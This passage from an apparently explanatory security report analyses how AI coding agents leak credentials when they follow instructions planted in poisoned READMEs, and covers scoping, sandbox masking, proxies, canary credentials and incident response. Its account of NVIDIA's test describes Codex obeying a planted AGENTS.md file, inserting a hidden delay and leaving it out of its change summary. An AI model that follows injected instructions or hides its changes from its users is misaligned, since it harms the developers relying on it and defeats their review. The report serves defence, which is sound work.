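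Like the rest of the sandbox, masking also doesn't cover Claude Code's own file-reading tool. On a Mac, sandboxed commands can't read a masked file at all, which breaks tools that need it. Users can mask just the secret part of a file by giving a pattern that matches it, but if nothing matches, the real file stays readable by default. Masking requires a decryption feature that is still experimental.

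Docker, whose software runs containers, offers a similar arrangement for its sandboxes. Docker can keep a secret in the operating system's keychain, and storing the secret is a separate step from approving its use. For custom secrets in its cloud sandboxes, Docker requires exact host names and doesn't accept wildcards, so a user can't accidentally approve a whole group of addresses.

### Official guidance and the evidence for it

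CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies recommend narrow, temporary credentials and say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them. An install assistant that runs unfamiliar code on a laptop that holds many administrator keys would fall well short of this advice.

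The NCSC published further advice on 20 August and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that the NCSC counts every credential an agent can use as part of its "blast radius", the area of possible damage. This includes SSH keys and websites where the agent is already logged in. The NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime and suggests using proxies to attach them. Its earlier advice was to revoke elevated access after each task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

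The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from any human user's. NIST, the American standards agency, is considering the same idea. Its draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), proposes treating agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation that runs under shared credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, and a conference talk in November covered NIST's next steps, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

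Giving the agent a separate identity helps after a theft because the company can disable the agent's access without locking out the developer, and can tell from its records which of them performed each action. An agent running in a laptop terminal normally uses the developer's own accounts, so the company can do neither.

The joint guidance and OWASP's cheat sheet recommend scoping but don't compare losses with and without it, so the case for scoping rests mostly on how it is designed to work. That case is strong for a single token, because if the service enforces its limits, a thief can't publish packages with a token that lacks permission to publish. How well scoping works for real teams is less certain, because people misconfigure tokens and may use their main key when a narrow one fails. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same poisoned READMEs with different credentials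 and measuring what a simulated thief could do with the ones that leaked.

### A worked comparison

A simple formula separates the effects of scoping from those of other defences:

Expected loss = C × T × H

C is the chance that the agent follows the planted instruction. T is the chance that the secret then leaves the machine. H is the harm an attacker can do with the secret while it remains valid.

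Suppose the same poisoned README reaches two machines (all figures here are invented). The first is a laptop that holds long-lived administrator keys to a company's cloud account, and a thief with those keys could do $500,000 of damage. The second is a container that holds one token, which is valid for an hour and can only read one private repository. Theft of that code would cost the company $5,000. Both machines run the same agent, which follows the malicious instructions 20% of the time, and 90% of its attempts to send the secrets to the attacker succeed.

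| Example | C | T | H | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 20% | 90% | $500,000 | $90,000 |
| Laptop, with a model that complies less often | 2% | 90% | $500,000 | $9,000 |
| Laptop, with tighter network limits | 20% | 9% | $500,000 | $9,000 |
| Container | 20% | 90% | $5,000 | $900 |
| Container, with tighter network limits | 20% | 9% | $5,000 | $90 |

Reducing any factor tenfold reduces the expected loss tenfold. Scoping helps most in this example because the narrow token is assumed to permit a hundred times less harm. It would help less if the difference were smaller.

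But scoping still limits the damage when attackers adapt, an advantage the arithmetic doesn't capture. An attacker can rewrite a README until more agents comply, or look for a permitted website that will accept stolen data, but a read-only token still can't be used to delete a database.

A credential's permissions and lifetime can be limited separately. If the laptop's administrator keys expired after an hour but a thief could still do $400,000 of damage, the expected loss would fall only from $90,000 to $72,000. That much damage is plausible because an automated attack takes seconds and could create new keys that outlast the old ones. If the container's read-only token never expired and the harm rose to $20,000 because the thief could keep copying new code, the expected loss would be $3,600, still far below the laptop's. Under these assumptions, restricting what a credential can do reduces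 the expected loss much more than shortening its life. A short lifetime helps most against thieves who store or sell keys before anyone uses them, and least against malware like Shai-Hulud, which used stolen tokens automatically.

The figures in the table assume that the README is poisoned. If only one README in 10,000 were, the expected loss per installation would be $9 on the laptop and 9 cents in the container. Preparing a container could easily cost more than $9 of a developer's time, but the developer can reuse it for other installations. The expected loss also understates the value of the container to a small company, which might not survive a $500,000 loss.

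The formula applies to one secret at a time, so the total harm from an attack that takes every credential on a machine is the sum of the harm from each. For a poisoned package, C would be the chance that the package runs, which may have little to do with how the model evaluates instructions.

### What scoping leaves open

A proxy prevents a thief from copying a credential, but an agent that obeys a planted instruction can still misuse it during the session. If the proxy attaches a token that can delete repositories, the agent can request a deletion, and the proxy will forward the request because it is going to an approved site. The joint guidance calls this a "confused deputy", in which someone with little access manipulates a trusted system that has more. A proxied credential therefore needs narrow permissions too. Even a read-only one lets the agent fetch private data, which it could then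 send to any other site the network rules allow.

The agent's own login is also at risk, since the agent has to authenticate to the service that runs the model. In the setup OpenAI describes, the agent's code can read the key that connects its environment to OpenAI, but that key can't authorise anything else. Users keep their more powerful key outside the environment. Docker lets users sign in on the host computer for agents including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so the login token never enters the sandbox. If the container in the worked comparison also held a login whose theft would cost $2,000, its expected loss would rise from $900 to $1,260.

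Scoping also can't remove harmful code from the finished project. NVIDIA demonstrated this in Codex's cloud service with the agent's internet access turned off. The researchers wrote a malicious library that detected when it was running in Codex and created an AGENTS.md file. The user asked Codex only to change a greeting. Following the planted file, Codex added a five-minute delay to the program and, in a comment, asked AI tools not to mention it. The automatic summary of the proposed change then didn't mention the delay.

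No secret left the container, but the delay would have affected every machine that later ran the program. A real attacker could have added code that stole credentials from the company's servers, and limiting a token to the container would not have prevented that. OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to what a malicious library can already do, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker was already running code in the container. A developer can reduce this risk by reading the actual changes, not just the agent's summary, before moving a project to a machine with real credentials.

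### Canary credentials

Canary credentials are decoys that raise an alarm when someone tries to use them. Owners place them where a thief might look, such as in a credentials file. Tracebit, which sells them, recommends putting them outside the agent's legitimate path. If nobody has a reason to use a decoy, any attempt to use it deserves investigation.

Decoy credentials avoid many of the false alarms that README scanners raise, because the alarm is triggered by an action rather than by a suspicious-looking document. They could also reveal thefts that would otherwise leave no trace. If every machine has a different decoy, the alarm shows which machine leaked it, but not which README or program was responsible.

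Canary credentials work best against attackers who copy every credential they can find. The Gemini CLI attack copied all the environment variables, so it would have picked up a decoy among them, but the alarm would have sounded only if the attacker tried to use it. An attack that uses a README to request one particular key would miss the decoy. An agent that can't find a working key might also set off a false alarm by trying the decoy, even without an attack, but the owner would still learn that the agent was using credentials nobody had given it.

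Tracebit's article says that canaries don't prevent a compromise, and it gives no figures for how many thefts they detect or how quickly. They help by shortening the time that stolen keys remain useful, which matters more for permanent keys than for a token that expires in an hour.

### What to do after a suspected theft

The order of the response matters because a thief may still have access to the machine. A sensible sequence is:

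1. Stop the agent and disconnect its machine or container from the network.
2. Using a different machine, revoke the credentials that can create other credentials or affect many people, such as cloud administrator keys and package-publishing tokens.
3. Revoke every other credential the agent could reach, including its own login and any open browser sessions.
4. Check the affected accounts for new keys, unfamiliar users, changed code and unexpected package releases.
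5. Create replacements with narrower permissions, and put them only on a clean machine.

Closing the agent's window may not complete the first step, because a program the agent has already started could keep running. According to Turner, the NCSC advises organisations to be able to cut off both an agent's network access and its connection to the model.

In routine maintenance, administrators often create a new key and switch to it before revoking the old one, so nothing stops working. After a suspected theft, that order gives the thief more time. OpenAI advises revoking credentials immediately if exposure is suspected, even though this may interrupt services that depend on them. Deleting the stolen file from the laptop doesn't help, because the thief's copy will work until the issuing service rejects it.

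Incident response should cover every secret the agent could reach, not only the one named in the README, because the agent may have run a program that collected more and the README may have changed since. Scoping saves the most work at this stage. The owner of the container in the worked comparison has one token to revoke, which may already have expired, while the owners of some machines in GitGuardian's data would have had more than a hundred.

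Someone should save the README, any linked pages and the agent's logs before deleting the container, but this should not delay revoking credentials. Logs on the affected machine may be incomplete or altered. The NCSC recommends recording the agent's actions and network traffic and protecting those records from changes.

The machine also needs to be checked for leftover changes before anyone uses it again. Forever Security's test file changed Codex's settings for the whole computer, and a malicious skill can leave instructions in an agent's memory files. If such changes remain, the next session could expose the replacement keys too.
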